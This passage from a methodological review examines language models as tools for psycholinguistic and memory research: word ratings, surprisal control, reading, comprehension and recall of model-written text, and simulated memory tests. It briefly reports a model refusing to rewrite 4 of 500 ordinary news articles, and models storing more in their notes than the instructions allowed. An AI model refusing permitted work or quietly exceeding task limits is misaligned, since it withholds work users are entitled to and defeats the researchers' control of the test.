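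A researcher using ChatGPT can specify anything she can put into words, such as the theme, the language or the kind of association, but she has to trust that the output fits the request. The False Memory Generator lets her set the number of lists, the size of the neighborhood and the distance of each lure, and it prints the distances. She can't simply ask it for lists about climate change, but she can restrict its vocabulary, for instance to abstract words. Word vectors are available for 157 languages, so the method also works in languages without association norms.

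Neither method matches words for length or frequency unless the researcher adds that step. Neither measures human associations directly, although Petilli and colleagues cite earlier evidence that words with similar vectors tend to have higher backward associative strength. The two methods would also work well together. ChatGPT could propose words on a theme, and the researcher could use the vectors to find those close to their own critical word and far from all the other critical words.

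### Natural sentences can fail and odd ones can work

A sentence's acceptability is how natural it sounds, as measured by people's ratings. This does not always match its validity, which is whether it produces the intended effect. Alzahrani (2025), in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, tested both in three experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
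|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Arabic | English |
| What AI made | the voice | the voice | the sentences |
| Raters | 20 second-language speakers | 27 native speakers | 10 native and 10 second-language speakers |
| Ratings | AI 69.3, human 65.8 (out of 100) | AI 68.6, human 81.3 (out of 100) | higher for AI |
| People in the main test | 26 second-language speakers | 21 native and 43 second-language speakers | 31 second-language speakers |
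| Expected effect | analyses disagree | yes, in native speakers | no |

Only the third of Alzahrani's experiments is about writing. The sentences in the first came from a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, and a commercial speech program read them aloud. Participants heard sentences like "the boy will eat the cake" while they looked at four pictures, only one of which showed something edible. In the original experiment, native speakers looked at the cake before they heard the word. Alzahrani's first analysis of the new data found that people looked at the right picture early, as expected. A second analysis tested whether this tendency grew while they listened, and found no sign that it did. Alzahrani counts the experiment as a failure to show the effect, but it would be fairer to call the result unclear.

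In the second experiment, native Arabic speakers used the verb to predict whether the coming noun would be singular or plural, and looked at the matching picture early. They did so even though other native speakers had rated the artificial voice far below a human one. That rating may be too harsh, because the raters may have disliked the pauses in the artificial recordings more than the voice. Those recordings had a three-second pause after each verb to give listeners time to predict, while the human recordings had none because of a mistake in the instructions. The ratings also can't show that AI speaks Arabic worse than English, since the two experiments used different speech programs and the English raters were not native speakers.

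For the third experiment, ChatGPT wrote 16 sentences with two-part subjects. The two parts either had the same form ("a kind teacher and a diligent student") or different forms ("a teacher who is kind and a diligent student"). People should read the second part faster if it has the same form as the first. They took 982 milliseconds on average when the forms matched and 1,018 when the forms differed. This difference was in the expected direction but far from statistically significant.

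Several explanations for the failures have nothing to do with AI. Alzahrani modeled the third experiment on a study by Wei and colleagues, who found the effect only as an interaction between two kinds of sentence structure. Alzahrani could test only one of them, and an experiment with 31 people reading 16 sentences would probably miss a small effect even if the sentences were perfect. The first experiment had just 26 people and eight sentences per condition.

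The first experiment also tracked people's eyes with their own webcams, about 24 times a second, which is much less precise than laboratory equipment. But the second experiment used the same method and found its effect, so the webcams can't be the whole explanation. The choice of participants is a more plausible explanation, because the second-language speakers in the Arabic experiment showed the effect late or not at all, though other studies have found that second-language speakers do use a verb's meaning to predict the next noun. Alzahrani also notes that the English voice spoke faster than the Arabic one and that listeners had no time to look at the pictures beforehand.

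None of the three main tests included human-made materials, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If the same participants had received both AI-written and human-made sentences, an effect that appeared with neither would have suggested a problem with the participants or the equipment, while one that appeared only with the human-made sentences would have suggested a problem with the AI's sentences.

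### Having a model rate the words

To match words on a property such as concreteness, a researcher needs a rating for every candidate word. Published norms often lack some of these ratings, and asking people to rate thousands of words is expensive. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gave GPT-4 almost the same instructions as human raters had received. The correlation between its ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.39, for how much a word makes people feel in control, to 0.86, for how similar two words are. GPT-4 was at least as close to the human average as a typical single rater in five of the six comparisons with data on individual raters.

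GPT-4 is an old model by now, and researchers have since worked out better ways to get ratings. The guide by Conde and colleagues recommends a prompt that explains both ends of the scale, gives a few example words for each and asks for nothing but a number. Instead of taking this number at face value, a researcher can use the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible answers. If it gives a word's familiarity a 10% chance of being 3, a 50% chance of being 4 and a 40% chance of being 5, the rating is

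$$0.1\times3+0.5\times4+0.4\times5=4.3.$$

This separates words that would otherwise all get a 4. It also helps to have the program check that every word has a rating, because models occasionally skip one, such as a taboo word, and every later rating is then matched to the wrong word.

Above all, Conde and colleagues advise checking any model's ratings against human ones before using them. They suggest checking about 1,000 items, and say that 10 to 15 raters per item are usually enough. Since people give roughly 1,000 ratings an hour, this takes 10 to 15 hours of participants' time in total. New human ratings are better than published ones because the model can't have seen them in training. If the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones is below about 0.7, the model's ratings are of little use. If it is as high as the correlation between separate groups of human raters,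 the researcher can use the model for the remaining words.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, sometimes improves a model's ratings. After training on 2,000 human ratings, a model's estimates of the age at which people learn Spanish words reached the human level of agreement, but the same approach helped little in English. Conde and colleagues found GPT-4o the best of the models they tried up to 2025, but note that this may not last.

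In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) had four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, rate 21 properties of 695 English words that children learn early. All four models' ratings correlated with human ratings at above 0.82 for concreteness and for how easily a word calls up an image, but none reached 0.45 for arousal, or how strong an emotion a word provokes. Giving the models human ratings for up to half of the words did not clearly improve their ratings of the rest.

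The models rated all 695 words in a single reply, which Conde and colleagues advise against, so the procedure may have caused some of the errors. Newer models may also do better. The study is still useful, mainly because it shows where errors can occur even when the correlation is high.

### What a high correlation can hide

In Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, people rated some function words, such as "in" and "more", as more concrete than others, such as "of" and "because", while the models gave all function words about the same low score. This barely affects the overall correlation between human and model ratings, which mostly depends on the large difference between words like "apple" and words like "because". But an experiment on memory for prepositions would compare words that the models rate about the same.

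The same thing happens whenever an experiment uses words from a narrow range. Let $r$ be the correlation between model and human ratings over the whole vocabulary, and let $k$ be the spread of the model's ratings among the chosen words, as a fraction of their spread over all words. If the model's errors are about equally large everywhere, the correlation among the chosen words is

$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{r^2k^2+1-r^2}}.$$

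With $r=0.9$ and $k=0.3$, this gives a correlation of only 0.53. A model that distinguishes concrete words from abstract ones very well may therefore be mediocre at ranking 40 fairly concrete nouns.

Errors that affect one kind of item are more dangerous, because they can create a difference between conditions. Trott found that GPT-4's ratings of 3,500 verb pairs correlated with human ratings at 0.81 overall, but it rated opposites as 2.5 points more similar than people did, on average. If a researcher used these ratings to match a set of opposites with a set of ordinary verb pairs on similarity, her participants would find the opposites much less similar than the other pairs. GPT-4 also overrated how closely two uses of a word are related when the meanings differ, as in "toast the strudel" and "toast the host", which would be a problem for any study of ambiguous words.

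A correlation also doesn't show whether a model uses the rating scale as people do. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, the smallest of the four models, correlated with people's at 0.83 on how easily the body can interact with a thing, but were distributed very differently. A researcher who picked all words above a certain score would select different words with the model's ratings than with people's.

Finally, model ratings can change how two properties relate. In human ratings, arousal was almost unrelated to the age at which children learn a word (a correlation of −0.03). The correlation was −0.25 with GPT-4o's ratings, so more arousing words seemed to be learned earlier, and +0.25 with GPT-4o-mini's, so they seemed to be learned later. Either model would have misled a researcher deciding whether words that differ in arousal need to be matched for the age at which they are learned. The human ratings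 should therefore include the kinds of items that the experiment will use. Averages also matter here as much as they do for recall scores.

### Controlling how predictable the words are

Language models have made one property much easier to measure than it used to be. Predictability is the probability of a word given the words before it. Psychologists traditionally estimate it by asking people to fill in a gap: if 70 out of 100 people complete "cream and ___" with "sugar", the predictability of "sugar" is 0.70. A language model computes such probabilities anyway in order to write. Researchers usually convert them to surprisal,

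$$s(w)=-\log_2 P(w\mid\text{preceding words}),$$

which is 1 bit for a word with a probability of one half and 6 bits for a word with a probability of 1 in 64. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so a difference in surprisal between two conditions can pass for the effect a researcher is looking for.

Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* that this is a concern only when the conditions differ in their wording and the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about something other than the statistics of language, such as knowledge of the physical world. Suppose people read that a steel ball smashed into a glass vase, and then either that the vase broke or that the ball broke. If they read the second version more slowly, they may be using what they know about steel and glass, or they may just have come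 across many more sentences about broken vases than about broken balls.

One solution is to choose sentences so that both conditions have the same average surprisal. This can be hard, since modern models also find implausible events improbable. It can also leave the researcher with an odd selection, because an implausible sentence that a model finds perfectly predictable is probably not a typical implausible sentence. For these reasons Trott and colleagues generally prefer to measure surprisal and include it in the statistical analysis. The researcher fits two models to the data, here for reading time (RT):

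$$\text{RT}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Condition}+\beta_2\,\text{Surprisal}+\varepsilon$$

$$\text{RT}=\beta_0+\beta_2\,\text{Surprisal}+\varepsilon$$

In practice, both also allow for differences between participants. If the first fits significantly better, the condition has an effect that surprisal doesn't explain. In a memory experiment, recall would replace reading time.

Surprisal fully accounts for some effects in people's responses to sentences, but not others. In one experiment, people judged whether it made sense to use an object in an unusual way, such as drying oneself with a shirt. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in their judgments, while the difference between sensible and senseless uses explained about a third and still had an effect after controlling for surprisal. But in studies of the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, GPT-3's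 surprisal fully accounted for the effects of a word's plausibility and its relatedness to the context.

Differences in predictability can also hide an effect. "She was chopping the carrots with a shovel" is more informative than the same sentence with "knife", and people sometimes process such informative sentences faster. But "shovel" is also less predictable, which slows them down, so the two effects may cancel out. In such cases, Trott and colleagues recommend matching the sentences for predictability, because correcting for it statistically may not reveal the hidden effect.

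This check matters more for model-written sentences than for most others. A model draws words from the same probabilities that define surprisal, so its sentences should consist mostly of words to which it assigns high probability, especially at a low temperature. People writing sentences for an experiment often have to fit in a particular word or structure, which may make their sentences less predictable. This difference could be one reason raters preferred ChatGPT's sentences in Alzahrani's third experiment, which did not measure predictability. If one condition uses model-written items and the other uses older, human-written ones, the two will probably differ in predictability even if the researcher has matched them on other properties.

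The sentences' surprisal should be measured with a different model from the one that wrote them, since a model is likely to assign its own wording a higher probability than people would. Commercial models often return probabilities for only the 5 or 20 most likely continuations, so the researcher will usually need a model she can download and run herself. She can also give a sample of the sentences to people as a gap-filling task. Raising the temperature makes the writing less predictable but also less coherent, so it is safer to generate many sentences and keep those whose surprisal falls in the same range as the human-written ones.

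## How people read, understand and remember model-written text

People may respond differently to model-written and human-written materials even if the two match on every property a researcher has measured. It also matters which response the researcher studies, because a reader can get through a text quickly and forget most of it, or understand every sentence of a story and still be bored. Low reading effort is therefore weak evidence of good comprehension, and neither guarantees good recall or engagement.

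### Reading effort

Researchers often measure reading effort with an eye tracker, which records where a person is looking. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second and then jump to the next. The total time they rest on a word is called its reading time, and a longer reading time generally means the word took more effort.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, compared human-written news articles with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026. They told the model to cover the same facts in its own words, without adding or leaving out anything of substance. It refused to rewrite 4 of the 500 articles, which left 496 pairs. To estimate reading times without having anyone read the texts, the researchers trained a program on eye-tracking data from earlier experiments to predict each word's average reading time, and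 applied it to both versions.

| Average per text | Human article | Model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511 | 496 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites also used rarer words and repeated words less often, which should slow readers down, but their words were easier to predict from context, which should speed readers up. Average surprisal was 6.5% lower in the rewrites, measured with a different model from the one that wrote them, so at least one recent model writes more predictably than people. The longer and rarer words were predicted to slow readers slightly more than the predictability sped them up, but the rewrites were short enough that their total predicted reading time was still lower.

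These are averages, and individual articles often changed in the opposite direction. The predicted time per word rose by 1.6% on average, but given how much the change varied between pairs, it probably fell in about three out of ten. It tended to rise most where the model had shortened the article most, so a prompt with a tight word limit may produce denser text.

For texts that people had read, the program's estimate of reading time per word was off by 15 or 16 ms on average, several times the 3.5 ms difference between the two versions. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but an error specific to model-written text would not. The program learned from human-written text, where long, rare words are usually also hard to predict. GPT-5.6 Terra used more long words but kept its text predictable. If the program even slightly overestimated the reading time of long but predictable words,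 this alone could explain why the rewrites seem slower per word.

In *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 107 native English speakers as they read short texts by three small open models, all now long out of date. Longer, rarer and more surprising words took more time to read, as they do in human-written text. This supports the general approach of Cekini and colleagues, though it can't show that their program gets the size of each effect right. The participants read no human-written texts, so the data also can't show whether model-written text takes more effort to read overall than human-written text.

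Reading times varied much more with the type of text than with the model that wrote it. People spent an average of 273 ms on each word they looked at in stories and 404 ms in poems, while the averages for the three models were all between 325 and 328 ms. A comparison of human and model writing could therefore easily go wrong if one side had slightly more poetry or dialogue. A standard readability formula also rates the stories as the easiest texts. Bolliger and colleagues describe them as the hardest by that formula, but a high score on it means that a text is easy.

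Even small differences in wording can change how long people study a text. If the news articles scrolled across a screen at 12 characters per second, the speed Georgiou and colleagues used for their stories, the average human article would take about 253 seconds and the average rewrite about 258, counting one space per word. The rewrite would take longer because its words are longer. Readers would get five more seconds with the rewrite, although it is supposedly quicker to read, and the extra time could explain why they remembered it better, if they did. Readers who set their own pace might instead spend less time on the rewrite. Researchers should therefore record study time in either case and check whether it differs between the two kinds of text.

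### Comprehension

Bolliger and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question after each model-written text. People answered 89% of the questions correctly when the software had always chosen the most likely next word, and 79% when it had drawn from the whole vocabulary according to the model's probabilities. Each version of a text had its own question, written by ChatGPT and checked by hand, and some questions may have been easier than others, so the difference is not good evidence that people understand predictable text better. The researchers included the questions to keep people attentive, and warn against using the answers to judge how difficult the texts were. The study also had no human-written texts for comparison, so it does not show whether people understand model-written text equally well.

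*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared summaries of papers written by GPT-4 with those written by scientists. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors for a short statement explaining the significance of their paper to people outside their field. Markowitz had GPT-4 write such statements from the abstracts of 800 papers, using instructions based on the journal's own. About 76% of the words in GPT-4's statements were common ones, compared with 70% in the scientists' statements.

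In the comprehension experiment, 250 people in the United States each read statements about five papers, with either GPT-4's version or the scientists' chosen at random for each paper. They answered a multiple-choice question and then, on a new page without the text, summarized the study in their own words. Two OpenAI models scored the summaries for accuracy without being told which version the person had read. The average score was clearly higher after GPT-4's statements (0.92) than after the scientists' (0.72). The multiple-choice answers also favored GPT-4, but not significantly. If Markowitz's estimates are log-odds, as is usual for this type of analysis, they correspond to about 65% correct for GPT-4's statements and 60% for the scientists'.

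Markowitz used the 20 pairs in which GPT-4's share of common words exceeded the scientists' by the most, so nearly every text by GPT-4 was also the simpler one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a model's authorship from the effect of simple language. Readers might have understood equally simple texts by people just as well, and Markowitz also credits the simple language. To separate the two effects, an experiment would also need simple statements by people and complex ones by GPT-4. If people understood statements of the same complexity equally well whoever wrote them, authorship would make no difference.

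Model-written text isn't always simpler than human-written text. GPT-4 used more common words than scientists when explaining research to non-specialists, while GPT-5.6 Terra used rarer words than journalists when rewriting their articles. This difference may depend more on the prompt and the human writers chosen for comparison than on the model.

Two other features of Markowitz's experiment could have favored GPT-4. First, GPT-4 was given only the abstract, while the scientists knew the whole paper, so the two statements may have differed in content as well as wording. A statement that makes fewer points is easier to summarize. Second, GPT-4 was one of the two scorers. If people borrowed phrases from the text they had read, the scorers may have rated GPT-4's phrases as clearer or more accurate than the scientists'.

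### Recall

The summaries in Markowitz's study are also close to a recall test, since people wrote them from memory and were told to be as detailed as possible. Both versions described the same research, so differences in topic can't explain why people wrote better summaries after reading GPT-4's texts. But they wrote them only a minute or so after reading, and people can't summarize a statement well if they never understood it, however good their memory is. The better summaries may therefore reflect better understanding alone.

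Georgiou and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between a story told by a person and stories written by GPT-4. The person's story, about a boy scout, has 19 clauses and 142 words. GPT-4's stories about the pool and the lake have 18 clauses each, and 147 and 149 words respectively. All three went through the same procedure.

Differences in recall between the stories may not be due to who wrote them. Because the text scrolled at a fixed speed, readers had 3.1 seconds per clause for the boy scout story and 3.6 or 3.7 seconds for GPT-4's stories. The boy scout story is also a transcript of spoken dialect, which may be harder to follow on a screen. But it mentions the 50-yard dash in two clauses, so a reader who recalls the dash once may get credit for both. A boy who nearly drowns while others look on may also be more memorable than a guest who falls into a pool at a wedding.

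The researchers checked GPT-4's scoring with the panic attack story, which an older OpenAI model had based on the boy scout story. But the prompt asked for a longer and more detailed story, so the panic attack story is no better a match.

More readers would not solve the problem. Suppose that average recall for short stories by the same kind of writer varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because some stories are just more memorable than others. The difference between one human-written story and the average of two model-written ones then has a standard error of

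$$10\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{2}}\approx 12$$

percentage points, even with an unlimited number of readers. The true effect of authorship would have to be around 24 points to stand out from chance. In reality the comparison is even weaker, because GPT-4's two stories come from the same template.

The other stories add a little evidence against a very large effect of authorship, which would probably have disrupted the roughly linear growth of recall with story length. But a difference of two or three clauses, which could be a sizable effect in a short story, is hard to see on a scale that goes up to 130 clauses.

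### Engagement

Psychologists call the feeling of being absorbed in a story transportation. It combines attention, mental images and emotion, and people report it on a questionnaire. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) measured it with far more stories than the recall comparison. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes, without internet access, to write a story of at most 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. Each student had a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote one story on each of the same topics. Another 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the readers had rated it.

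Readers rated their transportation (how absorbed they were in the story) at 4.90 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Readers found the two kinds of story about equally original, enjoyable and thought-provoking.

The significance test treated all 380 readers as independent, although about two people read each story. People who read the same story probably agree somewhat about how absorbing it is. If their ratings correlate at just 0.1, applying the formula for stories from a shared template to readers who share a story raises the p-value to slightly above 0.05. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the students' stories were more absorbing. The large number of stories is still a strength, because one very good or very bad story can't decide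 the outcome.

Appel and colleagues attribute the difference to personal pronouns, which made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. Stories with more pronouns were more absorbing, and in the statistical analysis pronoun use accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point difference. The gap was largest for words like "I" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the words in the students' stories and 0.2% in ChatGPT's. This fits the idea that a first-person narrator draws readers in. But the study didn't vary the pronouns experimentally, and students who chose to write in the first person may also have written better stories in other ways.

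The students' stories were also longer, averaging 406 words to ChatGPT's 318. The lengths overlapped so little that no statistical analysis can reliably separate the effect of length from that of authorship. Appel and colleagues found no significant contribution of length, but their estimate is so imprecise that length could explain all of the difference or none of it.

GPT-3.5 has long been obsolete, and the human writers were students with no particular training in fiction. Later comparisons disagree, according to Appel and colleagues, who cite Chu and Liu (2024) and Raffloer and Green (2025). In Raffloer and Green's study, for example, readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction stories more than stories by graduate students. The outcome probably depends on the genre, the model and the skill of the human writers.

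### Telling readers that a text is by AI

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can affect their response to it, regardless of who actually wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel (2024) gave people the same stories with different author labels. Appel and colleagues report that readers felt about 0.45 standard deviations less absorbed when the label named an AI as the author. That is roughly twice the difference between stories actually written by students and by ChatGPT. The label mattered less for science fiction, as the researchers had expected.

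Readers who see no label may still suspect that an AI wrote a text. In the experiment with 200 stories, people who thought that an AI had written their story also reported less transportation and enjoyment. They answered the question about AI last, so the suspicion may have made the story less enjoyable, or a dull story may have made them suspect an AI. On average, readers thought ChatGPT's stories only slightly more likely to be by an AI than the students' stories, and the difference was not significant. Only people who used chatbots a lot could tell them apart to some extent. Markowitz's readers thought GPT-4's simple statements more likely to be by a human than the scientists' complex ones.

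A memory experiment can therefore introduce a label effect by accident, for example if the consent form for one condition mentions AI and the form for the other doesn't. Researchers who have to disclose the use of AI before the experiment should use the same wording for everyone. Any question about who wrote the text should come at the very end, because asking it earlier could make people suspicious while they are still reading or recalling. Transportation ratings can't show whether a label also affects how much people remember.

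### How the texts themselves differ

The three comparisons of human and model writing used different models, tasks and human writers.

| | Cekini and colleagues | Markowitz | Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Human writers | journalists | scientists | students |
| Task | rewrite a news article | explain a paper to non-specialists | write an entertaining story |
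| The model's texts, compared with the human ones | slightly shorter; longer, rarer and more varied words; more predictable | more common words; easier to read by a standard formula | 22% shorter; fewer personal pronouns; more words for positive emotions |

Some of these differences are easy to remove. The stories GPT-4 wrote for Georgiou and colleagues are full of "I" and "my" because the prompt asked for personal stories. Bolliger and colleagues instead dropped every prompt for which any of the models had produced a first-person narrator. Researchers who want a particular narrator or length can ask for it in the prompt, although they should count the words themselves.

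Emotional tone needs more care. Words for positive emotions made up 5.5% of ChatGPT's stories and 3.6% of the students', while words for negative emotions were about equally common in both. The prompt asked for entertainment, so other prompts may give a different result. But a model might also add positive language to a story that should be neutral or sad, which would weaken the contrast between conditions in a study comparing memory for happy and sad events. Researchers could detect this by asking readers to rate the stories.

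Readers' ratings varied about as much for ChatGPT's stories as for those of 100 different students, although Appel and colleagues had expected the model's stories to be more alike in quality. Using a model therefore doesn't guarantee stories of uniform quality. The model's stories may still resemble each other in plot or style, because similar stories can receive different ratings.

### Separating authorship from everything else

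In many experiments, researchers don't need to know whether authorship matters. If a model writes the materials for all conditions in the same way, any effect of its style will usually be about equal across conditions and largely cancel out when they are compared. Authorship becomes a problem when one condition uses model-written texts and another uses human-written ones, or when a researcher wants to apply results from model-written stories to stories in general. Researchers who want to measure the effect of authorship directly have to separate the effects of content, wording and labels.

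A person and a model should each write a story from the same neutral outline, such as a list of 30 events, with the same instructions about length and narrator. In the comparison of news articles, every model-written text was a rewrite and every human-written text was an original, so readers may have been responding to the rewriting, which people can also do, rather than to model authorship. A shared outline avoids this problem and lets researchers use the same comprehension questions and recall scoring for both versions.

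With the content fixed, the researcher can run two comparisons. The first uses the stories as they were written, and shows whether people respond differently to model-written stories, including any effect of rarer words or fewer pronouns. The second uses only pairs that also match in length, word frequency and predictability (measured with a model that wrote none of the stories), and shows whether authorship makes a difference beyond these properties. If model-written stories are easier to remember only in the first comparison, their wording is the likely explanation. But the matched pairs may be unusual, because she has to discard the stories in which people and models differ most.

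The researcher then tells some readers that a person wrote each story and others that an AI did. A third group gets no label, as in most memory experiments. The labels are false for half of the stories in each of the first two groups, so the researcher has to tell participants the truth afterwards. Each person reads only one version of any outline, and the versions rotate so that every combination of author and label gets the same number of readers.

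For the two groups with labels, the analysis could look like this:

$$\text{Recall}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Source}+\beta_2\,\text{Label}+\beta_3\,\text{Source}\times\text{Label}+u_{\text{reader}}+v_{\text{outline}}+w_{\text{story}}+\varepsilon$$

Source and Label are each $-\tfrac12$ for a person and $+\tfrac12$ for an AI. With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the effect of who actually wrote the story, averaged over both labels, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of who readers believe wrote it. $\beta_3$ is the difference in the label's effect between AI-written and human-written stories. The terms $u$, $v$ and $w$ account for differences in how good readers' memories are, how memorable the outlines are and how well the stories are written.

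The shared outlines also reduce the number of stories needed. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of average recall between stories by the same kind of writer, $r$ the correlation between the two versions of an outline, and $\delta$ the difference the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, she needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\times 2\sigma^2(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

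pairs of stories, if there are enough readers for each. With $\sigma=10$ percentage points and $\delta=5$, this is 63 pairs if the two versions are no more alike than any other two stories ($r=0$). If sharing an outline makes them correlate at 0.8, 13 pairs are enough. A few more would be wise, since the formula is only approximate for small numbers and neither $\sigma$ nor $r$ is known in advance.

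The stories should also come from many people and several models. If one model writes all the model-written stories, the experiment measures the effect of that model's style with that prompt, just as a comparison with a single novelist would measure the effect of that novelist. Traits specific to that model could then be mistaken for general differences between model and human writing. With several models and prompts, researchers can check whether the effect of authorship is similar across them, and their findings are more likely to hold for later models.

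## Giving memory tests to a model

Testing dozens of stories on hundreds of readers is expensive, so a researcher may want to use a model to predict which stories people will remember. She can give the model the memory test and treat its score as a simulated participant's, or she can describe the material and ask the model how well people would remember it. A model that never forgets is useless for the first method, but it might still predict people's memory well with the second.

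### Why models don't forget by default

A model can copy the studied material as long as it stays in the input. To repeat a list of digits, it only has to find the digits it has just written in the original list and copy the one that comes next. Olsson and co-workers, whom Cao and colleagues cite, found components called "induction heads" that copy earlier text in this way.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models lists of up to 50 digits, using 30 versions of the prompt. All six repeated the lists almost perfectly. When they had to reverse the order, the smaller models got worse after 15 to 20 digits. That may be because reversal requires the digit before the matching place, so simple copying no longer works. People typically manage about five digits in reverse, so even the weaker models were far above the human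 level.

The usual ways of making people forget don't work on a language model. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 solve math problems between studying 120 words and taking a recognition test. With or without the math problems, it recognized every studied word it was tested on, because the list was still in its input.

### Ten tests for people and models

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most complete comparison so far. Their 50 participants were native English speakers in the United States, and 40 of them finished all ten tasks. Each of the nine models did every task under four conditions.

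The plain prompt only described the task. The human prompt told the model to simulate a participant in a psychology experiment and explained the conditions people faced, such as a text that would disappear after three minutes. The reminder prompt added that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes. In the fourth condition, which the researchers call the compactor, the model read the material, saved notes in four labeled slots, and then answered from the notes alone. The number of slots comes from the same estimate of working memory that Zhong and colleagues used in their tree model.

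The table compares people's average scores with those of GPT-5.4.

| Task (highest score) | People | Plain prompt | Reminder prompt | Notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits in order (20) | 6.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Repeat digits in reverse (20) | 5.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| Say if a letter matches the one 1, 2 or 3 steps back (100%) | 87% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Say if a word has appeared before, until the third mistake (100) | 34.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 19.2 |
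| Keep track of who lives in which city (10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Find routes on a memorized map (15) | 11.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Combine objects by memorized rules (15) | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Answer questions on the order of events in a story (10) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Answer questions on a factual text (10) | 7.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Retell a story (similarity to the original, up to 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

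Under the plain prompt, most of the models had near-perfect memory in all ten tasks, as Wang and colleagues report, but there were exceptions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, could reverse only 9 digits on average and made its third mistake in the word task after about 42 correct answers. One Qwen3 model scored zero on the letter task, but it repeated 20 digits without trouble, so it probably gave its letter answers in the wrong format.

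Asking the models to behave like people made little difference except in retelling, where most models became less exact when reminded that people forget. With that reminder, one of the Qwen3 models matched the human average of 0.604. In keeping track of who lives where, the reminder even raised GPT-5.4's score from 8.8 to a perfect 10. The larger and newer models were no better at imitating human memory than the others.

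The notes had a much bigger effect, but the effect depended on whether the model followed the instructions, which were to put one to three items in each slot and accept that the rest would be lost. Four slots with three digits each hold 12 digits, yet GPT-5.4 recalled 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled all 20, so both must have put more into their notes than the instructions allowed. The software limited the number of slots but not the amount of text in each. A researcher who wants a firm limit should have the software enforce it. She should also check that the limit isn't too severe, since GPT-5.4 did worse than people on the word task when it had only its notes.

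### Similar scores can hide different mistakes

To compare models with people, Wang and colleagues calculated a humanlikeness score for each task. Let $F_{\text{people}}(t)$ be the share of people who scored $t$ or less, $F_{\text{model}}(t)$ the same share for the model's runs, and $R$ the range of possible scores. Then

$$\text{Humanlikeness}=1-\frac{1}{R}\int\left|F_{\text{people}}(t)-F_{\text{model}}(t)\right|dt.$$

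If there are as many runs as people, the calculation pairs the two sets of scores in order, from lowest to highest, averages the differences and divides by $R$. Suppose three people repeat 5, 7 and 9 digits, and the maximum is 20. A model that always repeats 20 differs from them by 15, 13 and 11, an average of 13, so its humanlikeness is $1-13/20=0.35$. A model that always repeats 7 scores 0.93. One that always repeats none scores 0.65, so by this measure recalling nothing is much more humanlike than perfect recall.

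In the study, when Llama 3 8B had to rely on its notes, it recalled no digits, and its humanlikeness score rose from 0.32 to 0.68. Llama 3.3 70B recalled 7 digits from its notes and scored 0.93. All nine averages in this condition are whole numbers, which suggests that each model got the same result every time. People's digit spans vary, but a model with no variation can still score above 0.9 if its one result is close to what most people manage.

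The score also doesn't reflect what kind of mistakes a model makes. Under the reminder prompt, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the same number of digits as the original list, compared with 55% of people's. A typical wrong answer repeated an 11-digit list with only one digit changed, in the middle, which people rarely do. Models working from notes, however, often gave only the beginning of the list, such as 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1.

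Wang and colleagues also calculated how often a wrong digit follows another wrong digit. The figure was 71% for people, 56% for models under the reminder prompt and 94% for models with notes. People's errors may come in runs partly because leaving out one digit shifts all the later ones out of place.

Five of the nine models still averaged 20 digits under the reminder prompt, so nearly all the mistakes behind the 87% must have come from the other four, which all belong to the Qwen3 family. These data don't show what kinds of mistakes GPT-5.4 or Claude would have made if the prompt had made them forget.

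A realistic average may be enough for a programmer who wants to know whether an eight-digit code is too long for users to remember, but not for testing a theory of how people forget. Data from the reminder prompt would suggest that people keep the length and order of a list and misremember single digits, while data from the notes would suggest that they remember the beginning and lose the rest. Researchers should therefore compare the errors as well as the scores before using a simulated participant in a memory study.

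### Examples, interference and damaged notes

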